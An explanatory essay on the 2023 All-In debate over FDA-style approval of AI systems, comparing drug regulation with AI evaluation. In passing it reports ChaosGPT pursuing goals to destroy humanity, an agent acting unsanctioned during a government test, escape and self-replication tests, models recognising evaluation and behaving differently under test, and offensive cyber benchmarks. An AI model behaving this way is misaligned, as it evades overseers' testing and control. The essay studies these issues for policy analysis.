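# Chamath Palihapitiya's 2023 proposal for FDA-style AI approval and David Sacks's rebuttal

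## The setting: AI in spring 2023 and how drug approval works

In April 2023 the investor Chamath Palihapitiya proposed that the United States government review powerful AI systems before their release, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drugs. David Sacks, his co-host on the podcast *All-In*, replied that such a body would have no standard to judge by, greatly slow development and favour people with political connections. Understanding their dispute requires some knowledge of that spring's AI products and of how the FDA approves drugs.

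*All-In* is a weekly talk show on technology, business and politics whose four hosts all invest in technology companies. The Information, a technology news site, identifies Palihapitiya as the founder and chief executive of the investment firm Social Capital. He previously worked at Facebook, where he says he ran the platform through which outside developers launched their apps (*E124*, the episode with the main argument). Sacks was an early executive at PayPal, founded the workplace software company Yammer and co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. He later became President Trump's White House adviser on AI. David Friedberg founded the Climate Corporation, a farm data business, and backs companies in science and agriculture. Jason Calacanis, the moderator, invests in very young companies and has a second podcast, *This Week in Startups*. All four profit when small software companies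 can launch quickly, so a call for government review from one of them was unexpected.

### AI products in spring 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two months it had 100 million monthly users. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. In a New York Times column that April, Ezra Klein noted that people could use such a model to write code, pass the bar exam or draw up contracts. This range of uses made GPT-4 hard for lawmakers to classify under the European Union's draft AI law, which sorted systems by what people used them for.

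A chatbot user has to type each request. With Auto-GPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards published on 30 March 2023, the user only states a goal. The program has a language model break the goal into a list of tasks, and the results of each task can add new ones to the list. Programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal are called AI agents. Sacks gave listeners the example of a friend who had asked Auto-GPT to plan a wine tasting in Healdsburg, California, for a group with children. The program found a venue with a lawn and a bocce court, and produced a schedule, a budget and a checklist. The friend meant to book the venue and follow the plan. Auto-GPT was about two weeks old by then, and Sacks said that 45,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had already marked it as a favourite.

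Early agents were also unreliable. They lost track of long plans and repeated their own mistakes, and the best-known attempt to misuse one achieved very little. In early April a user set up a modified Auto-GPT called ChaosGPT and gave it five goals: to destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, manipulate people and attain immortality. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it ran on GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4, and could browse the web, save files and execute code. The user switched on "continuous mode", which lets the program act without asking permission at each step. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* reports that an on-screen warning then said the program might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise.

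ChaosGPT first searched Google for the most destructive weapon and found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1961. Its written plan called for an article about the results and, later, strategies for using such weapons, while staying within the law. Futurism reported that ChaosGPT had trouble enlisting a second GPT-3.5 agent, which replied that it stood for peace. When Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* appeared, the program's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

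ChaosGPT did little to show that AI could already do great harm, but it was fairly good evidence that somebody would ask it to. The hosts divided along similar lines. Sacks called it "kind of a joke" and thought people were crediting AI with powers it did not yet have, though he expected it to gain them. Palihapitiya stressed the speed of progress, saying that new iPhones had come once a year, whereas AI advances were now arriving in days and weeks. He said a would-be hacker who once needed technical skill would soon need only to type an instruction. Calacanis mentioned a copy of the phone game Flappy Bird that somebody had made in an hour with AI tools. Sacks agreed that small teams could now build a first product faster, but he thought AI was still years away from replacing whole teams.

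Unease about the pace of AI development had spread well beyond the show. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, a newsletter column from that spring, asked whether the law should let people run models as large as GPT-4 on a laptop. It also raised the possibility of a new federal agency that might require certain kinds of safety testing.

### Earlier proposals for an "FDA for AI"

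Others had compared AI to drugs several years before Palihapitiya did. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, collected the main proposals for a special AI agency and traced them back to 2017. It observed that the idea comes and goes with attention to the industry. Andrew Tutt argued in "An FDA for Algorithms" that complex drugs resemble algorithms whose inner workings nobody can see. He also argued that the FDA had learned its job through a century of crises, which a regulator of algorithms could study instead of repeating.

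In "AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials", Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell proposed a more detailed design. They called for a body with the legal authority of a government agency and the technical skill of an organisation like ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. Its members would include psychologists and sociologists as well as programmers. Since most code needs no close oversight, they wanted set trigger points for when a review should happen and how strict it should be, and they noted that the FDA itself has more power over medicines than over nutritional supplements. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, writing about outside audits of AI, added that the FDA was already approving medical devices with AI in them. In a January 2022 poll, 52 percent of respondents favoured a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with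 drugs.

Palihapitiya's post reached a larger audience than any of these proposals had. Calacanis said it had more than 1.2 million views by the time the hosts debated it.

### How the FDA approves a drug

In 1937, a badly prepared medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoned and killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* retells this history as a lesson for AI. Congress responded to the deaths the next year by requiring manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. The modern approval procedure has five stages.

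Drug development begins in the laboratory, where researchers look for promising compounds and test them on cells and animals to answer basic questions about safety. The FDA's *Drug Approval*, a case study for the public, describes this stage as starting with tens of thousands of candidate compounds and taking three to six years.

Next the developer, whom the FDA calls the sponsor, needs permission to test the drug on people. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, the sponsor files an Investigational New Drug application with the animal results, manufacturing details, trial plans and information about the investigators who will run the trials. A team that includes a physician, a statistician, a chemist and a pharmacologist has 30 days to review it. The team can let the trials begin or impose a "clinical hold", which stops them until the sponsor fixes the problem. Holds are rare, and the FDA more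 often sends comments on how to improve a trial.

The trials themselves come in three phases, and many drugs drop out along the way. The FDA gives these typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and refine the questions for phase 3 | About 33% |
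| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps, and catch rarer side effects | About 25–30% |

Together, those rates mean that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through. A trial also needs an agreed measure of success, called an endpoint. The AI Now Institute notes that FDA staff and the manufacturer negotiate the endpoint, which varies with the disease. On the podcast, Palihapitiya took this negotiation as a model for AI, but Sacks doubted that anyone yet knew what to measure.

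A sponsor with good results then submits a New Drug Application, which the FDA's *Step 4* describes as the "full story" of a drug. The FDA has traditionally required data from two large controlled trials. It takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. Its stated goal is to act on at least 90 percent of standard applications within ten months of receiving them. Reviewers weigh benefits against risks, so they may approve a drug with serious side effects if the disease is worse.

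The FDA continues to monitor a drug after approving it, because trials with a few thousand participants cannot reveal every danger. The agency collects reports of harm from doctors and companies and searches health records for patterns. It can also order further studies or restrict distribution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2018). Companies have a strong reason to cooperate while they are seeking permission to sell a drug, but the AI Now Institute found that the agency's ability to act drops markedly once the drug is in use.

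The ranges in the FDA's case study add up to between nine and a half and fourteen years, although animal studies can overlap with human trials and shorten the total. Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group, estimates an average of 8.5 years from early laboratory work to approval. Government review accounts for less than a year of either figure. Before 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews, the average decision took 21 to 29 months, according to Pharmacy Times (2025). Sacks complained on the show that drugs take many years to get approved, and nearly all of that time is spent on testing.

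The FDA has four faster routes to drug approval. Priority review cuts the target time for a final decision from ten months to six, according to *FDA's Expedited Drug Approval Programs*, a guide by ACS CAN, the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm. Accelerated approval shortens trials by letting a sponsor show an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of longer survival. Fast track speeds the development and review of drugs for serious conditions that lack a good treatment, and the breakthrough therapy route does the same for drugs that may prove substantially better than existing ones.

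Emergency use authorisation is separate from all of these. In a declared emergency, the FDA can allow a product on less evidence than full approval requires, with monitoring afterwards. PlainTrial's *Understanding Clinical Trial Phases* adds that the manufacturer must complete the normal process to keep selling the product after the emergency ends. Palihapitiya had this route in mind when he said that some approvals take days. It is a precedent for fast approval, but an exceptional one, and the FDA still judges evidence that has already taken time to gather.

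### What makes it "approval regulation"

Political scientists call this arrangement approval regulation. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), co-written by the FDA historian Daniel Carpenter, defines it by two linked powers: a regulator makes a firm test its product before going further, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The definition covers decisions during development as well as the final one, so it includes the 30-day review before human trials. Under approval regulation for AI, a company could not release a system to the public until a government body had reviewed it.

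Much regulation has only one of the two powers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told developers of certain powerful models to report safety test results to the government, but did not give officials the power to veto a model based on those results. When a firm can get a licence just by filling in a form, the government has a veto but requires no testing. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two powers reinforce each other when combined. Because a drug company cannot sell a drug without test results that the FDA accepts, the FDA can shape how companies test. And because the company will seek approval for another drug in a few years, it has a strong motive to stay on good terms with the agency.

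Carpenter and Ezell also list the conditions that drug approval depends on. The regulator needs a definite product to approve, which in medicine is the molecule. It must know which firms are developing such products, be able to see when they run tests, and have reliable ways of measuring risk. Drug reviewers know, for instance, that many medicines strain the liver, and they have decades of statistics on how to detect the damage. It also helps that the number of firms is manageable and that insurers and doctors make it hard to sell an unapproved drug on any scale. In these terms, Sacks's complaint about the missing standard for AI was about measurement, and Friedberg's objection that anyone can write and run software anywhere was about the regulator's ability to see who is doing what.

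### Timeline of the 2023 dispute

The argument ran for a little over five weeks.

- 11 April: Palihapitiya posted his proposal on Twitter. The date comes from the post's identification number, which encodes the time of posting.
- 14 April: All-In (2023) released episode 124, with about 35 minutes on how to regulate AI. The same day Palihapitiya (2023), in *What I read this week*, put at the top of his reading list an Axios report that Senator Chuck Schumer was laying the groundwork for Congress to regulate AI.
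- 25 April: The Information published Palihapitiya's longer defence of the idea, "The Case for Big Action to Regulate Artificial Intelligence". Social Capital's *Quick Essays* lists the firm's own copy under 9 May, a date that readers can mistake for the original one.
- 4 May: The Information reported on a call with its subscribers about AI regulation, with Palihapitiya on the panel.
- 16 May: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee, a date confirmed by Technically Optimistic's *Episode 2, Part 1*, and asked for an agency to license the most capable AI. At the same hearing the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an "FDA-like regulatory regime".
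- 19 May: The hosts took up Altman's testimony in episode 129, which All-In Podcast Summary's *E129* (2023) lists under that date.

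## How Palihapitiya's approval system would have worked

Palihapitiya's Twitter post stated only the principle. He worked out most of the mechanism aloud on *All-In*, while his co-hosts questioned him, and then wrote an essay on why technology companies should welcome oversight.

### Why he wanted a new agency

Palihapitiya's post argued that the government adds a layer of review when people create things with "broad societal impact", and that AI would need one too. He cited the FDA, which must approve a new drug before it is sold, the Federal Aviation Administration, which reviews new modes of air travel, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews new securities (tradable investments such as shares). He thought the FDA's process would be the easiest to adapt.

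These precedents differ in what the regulator reviews. The SEC checks whether a company has told investors what they need to know, and does not decide whether the investment is good. Only the FDA and the aviation regulator judge the product itself.

Calacanis read the post aloud on All-In and asked Palihapitiya whether he really wanted developers to submit their tools to the government. Palihapitiya replied that AI would be regulated one way or another. Without an approval system, he feared a repeat of Section 230, the provision of a 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress passed it before today's social networks existed and has never agreed on a replacement, so courts have had to apply it to services its drafters did not foresee. That spring the Supreme Court was considering *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about whether the protection covered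 YouTube's recommendations.

Palihapitiya expected the same to happen with AI. Congress would write a "brittle" law, or the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission would stretch an old one to cover AI, and the dispute would end up before Supreme Court justices, whom he considered the last people who should decide it. In May 2023 the Court decided *Gonzalez* without ruling on Section 230, which supports his complaint about stalemate better than his fear that judges would rewrite technology law.

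Palihapitiya argued that an agency could adjust as the technology changed. He liked the FDA's specialist staff and its choice of faster and slower routes, and he considered it to be at arm's length from politics, although the President appoints its commissioner. He wanted a new organisation and warned against forcing the job on an existing one. Congress would still have to define what the new agency covered, and that definition could itself be brittle. Carpenter and Ezell note that critics have faulted the American and European definitions of high-risk AI models both for covering too much and for covering too little.

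"The Case for Big Action to Regulate Artificial Intelligence", Palihapitiya's essay in The Information, makes an economic argument. Palihapitiya opens by observing that people in technology balk at any mention of regulation. He answers that expert oversight has helped economies grow, even where it came late or worked badly at first, and calls regulation a "boundary condition of capitalism". He thought oversight would help the industry grow, which is a stronger claim than that safety is worth some lost growth.

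### One agent's path to release

Under Palihapitiya's scheme, a developer working alone could, without approval, write an agent like Auto-GPT that plans outings and books venues and run it at home. Palihapitiya compared this freedom to the drug industry, where a chemist may make any compound and needs approval only to sell it. The comparison slightly understates the FDA's control, since a drug company also needs permission before its first human trial, years before it has a drug to sell.

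Review would begin when an agent was about to run "in the wild". Palihapitiya variously described this point as commercialising a product, making it available to everybody, or running it on the open internet, and these descriptions cover different programs. A rule about sales would not have covered Auto-GPT, which was free, but a rule about internet access would have covered it from the first day, because such an agent starts searching websites and sending requests to other companies' software as soon as it has a goal. He seems to have meant the wider rule. When Friedberg asked about privately run code, Palihapitiya answered that an agent like this needs the internet and that somebody hosts it. Programs that ran purely locally could stay unreviewed.

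The developer would then submit the agent to the new body. Its experts, who would have doctorates in the field, would agree with the developer on what to measure, as the FDA does with a drug company. They would then run the agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where they could watch its behaviour without it affecting outside systems. Palihapitiya knew this method from Facebook, where his team had run outside developers' code in a sandbox, worked out what it was meant to do and told them whether it could go live. He pointed out that Apple and Google also review phone apps before release.

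For AI he imagined something much bigger, a copy of the internet sealed off from the real one, with a second sealed copy running in parallel. He did not explain what the second copy was for, but it looks like a control that would let reviewers compare a world containing the agent with one without it. That would also explain why his post called for a framework to understand how a model behaves and its "counterfactual". He thought the experts could tell a good agent from a bad one, probably within weeks.

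This would be hard to build, as the outing planner example shows. A copy of the internet contains web pages but not the people behind them, so reviewers would have to simulate the venue manager who answers the agent's email and the bank that accepts or refuses the payment. Sealing the copy is also difficult. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, has reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during a routine test and has since changed its test security.

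Once approved, the agent could run on what Palihapitiya called "bare metal", meaning real servers outside the sandbox. He expected the government to require every provider of AI computing power to check for approval and refuse to host unapproved agents, and he named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies it could work with. If a developer moved an unapproved agent to a server abroad, American networks would block traffic from that server's address.

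The system would have needed a threshold to separate agents that require review from ordinary software that also uses the internet, and a standard for approving those agents. Palihapitiya gave neither in the post or the podcast. Sacks used the example of the friend's wine tasting to press him on whether an agent should pass if it is harmless in 99.9 percent of cases but a reviewer can imagine a harmful use for it. Palihapitiya wanted the experts to judge how good, important and disruptive a model was, but he did not say how to weigh these qualities.

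Palihapitiya did not address updates. An approved drug remains the same molecule, but an agent's developer may change its code every week, and the company supplying the language model may replace it without any action by the developer. Carpenter and Ezell treat this as a basic obstacle. Further training or changes to the surrounding software can alter a model's risks, so a regulator has to decide which changes create a new product. They also ask who should apply for approval. The lab that trained the model knows most about it, but the developer who built the agent decides what it can do, and small developers often lack the money and inside information to test it thoroughly.

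Monitoring after release could catch some of what an early review missed. A commentary in Fortune (2026) recommended testing before release as a baseline and continuous independent assessment afterwards. But the FDA's record is a reason for caution. A study cited by Carpenter and Ezell found that, within five years, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies of drugs approved in 2008.

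### Control over software that can run anywhere

Friedberg thought it was nearly impossible to regulate what software people write. He said that, by some estimates, GPT-4 took up only a few terabytes, so anyone who obtained a copy could keep it on a hard drive and run it on servers in any country. Someone planning an attack would set up their own machines instead of renting space from Amazon, or use a virtual private network to disguise where their traffic came from. Stopping them would require monitoring and firewalls across the open internet, and Friedberg believed the proposal would lead to this whether or not Palihapitiya intended it.

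Sacks also doubted that the new controls were necessary. Hacking and data theft are already crimes. People can forge letters in Microsoft Word and fake accounts in Excel, and the law punishes those acts without restricting the software. Palihapitiya replied that prosecution would come too late if someone told an AI agent to exploit a flaw in Windows and crash a plane.

Calacanis defended Palihapitiya by comparing AI to cars. You may build a car without brakes and drive it on your own land in Napa, but it must meet federal safety standards before you take it on a public road. The comparison works for people who want to follow the law, but Friedberg was talking about people who don't, and software is far easier than a car to copy and move across a border.

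Palihapitiya responded to the problem of foreign servers by saying that if somebody ran an agent from Tajikistan, Americans would not take years to realise they should block addresses from places whose oversight they did not trust. This concedes a good deal to Friedberg, because blocking traffic by country of origin is a kind of national firewall. Such blocking would also fail against an attacker who rented or hijacked a computer inside the United States.

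Friedberg's other worry was that more than 180 countries would never regulate together, so work would move to wherever the rules were loosest. Palihapitiya did not want a global body. According to a page of predictions from All-In, he expected Europe, Canada, Japan and China each to have its own regulator, with much overlap in their rules, as with medicines. The history of drug regulation gives him some support. European countries long had weaker standards than the United States, but Carpenter and Ezell report that Europe moved towards the American standard instead of weakening it. They add that common rules would matter far more for AI than for drugs, because harm from a model can spread across borders.

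Their analysis distinguishes between training a frontier model and modifying an existing one, which the podcast did not separate. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the data centre's owner may be able to detect it. Palihapitiya was therefore right to look to the hosts for enforcement, but this method suits training a large model better than running a small agent, and his proposal left the building stage unregulated. Many small developers can modify an existing model with much less equipment, and a regulator may never hear of them.

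How much this matters depends on which models people can download. Auto-GPT relied on models that OpenAI kept on its own servers, so in April 2023 OpenAI could have cut off a dangerous agent without anyone policing the internet. No company can cut off an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. In tests that the AI Security Institute ran in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones. Later cyber tests found smaller gaps, although the institute cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability. On those figures, refusing approval to a dangerous model would give defenders several months before an equivalent became available to anyone, which is useful but much less than the control Palihapitiya described.

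A review at the point of release would also come too late for some risks. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug sits harmlessly on a shelf, while somebody can steal an unreleased model and use it. Developers also use their own models before releasing them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, as more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, concentrated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on such internal use, which Palihapitiya's scheme would not have covered.

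### The missing standard

Sacks argued that the experts in a new AI agency would have no idea how to decide whether to approve anything, because nobody had an AI equivalent of the double-blind trial. In these trials, which are the gold standard for drug regulators, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the real drug.

Palihapitiya called it "laughable" to suggest that this could not be done. He said drug approval is less standardised than Sacks implied, because the company and the FDA negotiate over what to measure and how. He was also willing to bet that if teams from OpenAI and Google's DeepMind had to agree that a model was safe to release, they would find a systematic way to test it. He was right that companies negotiate with the FDA, but in 2023 the two labs had far less data on harm to base a negotiation on than the FDA had.

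Carpenter and Ezell are closer to Sacks on this point. They argue that perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI is that drug testing relies on large samples and well-defined risks, a model that fits AI poorly. A reviewer of a frontier model may be unable to estimate the probability of a known danger, and there may be other dangers that no one has thought of. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and it mainly finds the failures they think to look for. Similarly, the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

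By 2026 testers could measure some dangerous abilities quite well. The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 frontier systems for skills including cyber, chemistry and biology. One of its cyber tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The institute found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16. A regulator could use scores like these to compare models or set a limit.

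The institute then built a harder test called Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated business network with no deliberately planted way in, whose design had passed a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Palihapitiya's estimate of weeks therefore looks reasonable for running such a test once someone has built it.

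It is less clear what such a result would mean for approval. The institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team defended the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test measured what the model can do, but a regulator would also have to judge how the product behaves as sold, with its safeguards on, and how easily users could get around them.

Companies have written the kind of thresholds that Palihapitiya left out. OpenAI classes a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. After early tests of its forthcoming Astra model, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached this level. A drug company with an uncertain result has to run another trial or go without approval. An AI regulator would need to decide in advance whether a developer must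 likewise resolve such doubts before release.

Testers have much weaker evidence about how a model will choose to behave. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious problem for a regulator, because a test that might miss danger cannot justify approving a model. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of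 the report.

One difficulty is that an AI model may recognise when it is being tested. Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that training might teach advanced models to behave well under examination and differently in use. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own assessment, that its models may notice they are being evaluated more often than the company believes. Sacks's comparison with drugs is apt in a way he did not mention. Drug trials use blinding to keep people's expectations from distorting the result, but nobody yet has a dependable way to keep a model from knowing it is being tested.

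Even a written threshold and generous access do not guarantee that reviewers and a company will agree. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on AI speeding up AI research, the reviewers had extensive access to Anthropic's private data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

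Palihapitiya's bet on DeepMind and OpenAI has proved partly right. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's pilot assessment in early 2026, so competing companies will submit to the same outside examiner. Judging each other's models would be harder. Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR had found most informative out of METR's published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. A public agency whose staff are bound to secrecy could examine material that no company would show to a rival.

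The agency could also require companies to show it the evidence. METR depends on the companies' cooperation, and AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) observes that AI companies lack the drug industry's motive to comply and that the richest can treat fines as a routine expense. Legal power to withhold approval would therefore improve the evidence that reviewers receive, but it would not give them a way to detect misalignment.

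Carpenter and Ezell think regulators might learn what to measure by starting with lighter rules, such as requirements to register models and report on them. American drug regulation began similarly. A 1906 law let the government inspect most medicines and remove them from sale. Advances in pharmacology and public crises helped bring about review before sale, but only in the 1930s. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the danger of repeating that history with AI, where the first crisis could be hard to recover from.

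## Sacks's argument that approval would favour insiders

Sacks argued on All-In that reviewers would have to rely on their own judgement because there was no agreed test to apply, and he expected that judgement to favour people who know how to influence officials. He made these points separately, between interruptions, but together they form a causal argument.

Sacks argued that because approval would depend on discretion, developers would have to go to Washington and win officials over. Big donors and the politically connected would get their projects approved, while the next Mark Zuckerberg, working in a dorm room, would not know how to compete and would struggle to wait for a decision. That would end what Sacks called permissionless innovation, the freedom to build and release software without asking an authority first. Other countries would not slow down and would overtake the United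 States. Sacks credited permissionless innovation with all the economy's progress over the previous 25 years, which was an exaggeration, since those years also produced new drugs and aircraft that needed approval.

Palihapitiya inadvertently helped this argument when he held up drug companies' negotiations with the FDA as a model. Sacks replied that a college dropout would then have to learn to negotiate with regulators, and that this would "of course" become a game of political connections. The flexibility both men were describing lets an agency keep up with new technology, but it also gives applicants something to lobby about. Negotiation does less harm if the agency and the applicant agree on the measure before anyone has seen the results, because the data then limit what either can claim.

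Sacks also objected to the cost. He said that starting a drug company takes hundreds of millions of dollars, and that no drug company is two guys in a garage, as many of Silicon Valley's biggest companies once were. Friedberg questioned motives, saying that fear of AI seemed to spread most easily among people with significant assets to lose.

In April Sacks described the insiders as donors and people with friends in government. He did not accuse the AI companies themselves of wanting regulation. He said it was "way too early" to regulate because the harms were still speculative and nobody knew what to regulate, but he did not rule regulation out. He wanted to see first how people misused the tools and what safeguards the industry developed. He did not say what evidence would persuade him that it was time to regulate.

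### Company safeguards, prosecution and police AI

In the meantime, Sacks proposed that AI companies restrict harmful uses of their own products, prosecutors charge people who used those products to break the law, and police get their own AI tools. If someone used AI to create fraudulent websites in bulk, he expected law enforcement's AI to find them fairly easily.

His model was Bitcoin. Early critics said the currency was good for little except crime, and pointed to Silk Road, an online drug market. Then companies such as Chainalysis learned to trace payments through Bitcoin's public ledger, and prosecutions followed. The hosts' own example, the case of James Zhong, shows a limit of this approach. Zhong exploited a flaw in Silk Road's payment system in 2012 to withdraw far more Bitcoin than he had deposited, and federal agents did not seize the coins until November 2021. Investigators could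 still recover the stolen money after nine years, but they could not reverse the harm from a plane crash like the one Palihapitiya had in mind.

Palihapitiya asked whether Sacks was willing to hand society's responsibility to OpenAI. Sacks answered that he did not trust company safety teams on censorship, but wanted to see how far they could get. His answer left a gap in his argument, because private companies can favour insiders too. A founder whose product runs on OpenAI's model already needs OpenAI's continued permission, and OpenAI may be a competitor. The best defence of Sacks's position is that a founder whom one company refuses can go to another or download an open-weight model, but could not go to a second federal regulator.

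Calacanis also favoured self-regulation, but he wanted AI companies to organise it collectively, as the film industry did when it created its own ratings system and so avoided a government one. An industry board rates films on a common scale before their release, and cinemas do most of the enforcing, whereas Sacks described separate companies each policing its own customers by its own rules. Calacanis wanted the industry to act immediately, to forestall what he called the "massive heavy hand" of government.

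A ratings board for AI would have needed the common standard that Sacks said did not exist. It could also have favoured insiders. The trade association of the major Hollywood studios helps run the film ratings board, and independent film-makers have long complained that the board treats their films more harshly than studio films.

### What Palihapitiya said about the burden on small firms

Palihapitiya answered that biotech companies also innovate without permission until they have something to sell. That freedom helps software founders less, because they often learn what a product is for by releasing it and watching how people use it.

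Palihapitiya also thought Sacks was wrong to judge the cost of software review by the cost of drug approval. Drug trials are expensive because a company has to test a compound on hundreds or thousands of people of different ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds. He argued that software reviewers would need only a sandbox and a few weeks, so a garage start-up could survive review. Building his sealed copy of the internet would still be expensive, and he did not say whether taxpayers or applicants would pay for it.

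In his last reply, Palihapitiya conceded some of the harm to small developers, saying review might cause them "a little bit more friction". But he considered the worst outcomes, including those from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), bad enough to justify slowing some of these developers down. Sacks disputed the danger and never weighed it against the harm to small developers.

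Palihapitiya had something to lose from that friction, because Sacks expected an approval agency to shut out the kind of tiny teams Palihapitiya was considering backing. Earlier in the same episode, Palihapitiya had said three or four people could now build a first product that once took 40 or 50, and he talked of funding hundreds of one-person teams to compete with large software companies. He wondered whether the right size for a fund over the next four years was $50 million, when his fourth had been $1 billion.

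### Altman's testimony and the charge of regulatory capture

A month later, at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write. According to HYGO News' *Samuel Altman, CEO, OpenAI (ChatGPT) on AI regulations, Senate Hearing*, Altman, who headed the best-known AI company, first proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted audits by independent experts and specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. The tests at least partly answered Sacks's complaint that nobody knew what to test for.

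Kennedy then asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman said that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. The exchange is a strong example of what Sacks feared, that approval would favour insiders. But Altman had also told the senators that regulation should weigh most on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and should not slow small start-ups or open-source projects.

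The hosts discussed the hearing three days later in episode 129, spending about 37 minutes on it and AI regulation, according to All-In's chapter list. *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators* (2023), a summary of the episode, quotes Sacks saying that Altman "just went straight for the end game here, which is regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that a regulator or its rules come to serve the firms being regulated, usually the established ones. In April Sacks had warned that well-connected applicants would exploit an agency once it existed, and now he was accusing the market leader of asking for the agency to protect its lead.

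In the same summary, Palihapitiya still supports "thoughtful oversight" and remarks that, for the first time in modern history, Silicon Valley was more cautious about a technology than Wall Street. He seems to have taken the industry's caution as a sign of real danger, while Sacks saw it as a business strategy.

Open models made the accusation more plausible. Summify's *Sam Altman plays chess with regulators* records that the episode contrasted Altman's licensing plan with the rapid spread of such models, and the hosts discussed MPT-7B, which the start-up MosaicML had just released. MosaicML said it had trained the model in nine and a half days for about $200,000. MPT-7B was much weaker than GPT-4, but if small companies could keep improving models for about that price, OpenAI had a commercial reason to want licensing requirements that they would struggle to meet.

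The venture capitalist Bill Gurley made the same point at the podcast's conference that September. As Fortune (2023) reported, he said the leading companies were spreading a negative message about open source "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". Econlib, a free-market economics site, accused OpenAI of rent-seeking, which means pursuing profit by restricting competition rather than by serving customers better. It argued that a company that gains market power through its own products can still leave society better off, while one that gains it through regulation destroys value.

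These arguments establish a motive but don't show that it explains the policy. Altman's later conduct fits neither account neatly. In May 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, testimony that Fortune (2025) called "worlds away" from 2023. If he had proposed licensing to protect OpenAI's lead, it is odd that he dropped it while OpenAI was still ahead, and if he had proposed it out of concern about danger, it is just as odd that he dropped it when models were more capable. A commentator quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, noted that the administration had also changed, from Biden's to Trump's, and that the discussion had moved from reining AI in to building it out. Altman may have adjusted to his audience.

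### Testing the chain against other industries

Sacks offered only a general appeal to the drug industry as evidence for his argument. Research on other approval systems supports some steps in the argument better than others.

The link between unclear standards and delay is fairly strong. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern studied high-risk medical devices, which need FDA approval. The first company to submit a new type of device waited about seven months (34 percent) longer than the next company with a similar one. The novelty of the technology explained little of the gap, but waits fell once the FDA had published objective guidelines. Small firms were also less likely to go first. An AI agency without written standards would put nearly every applicant in the position of those first device makers.

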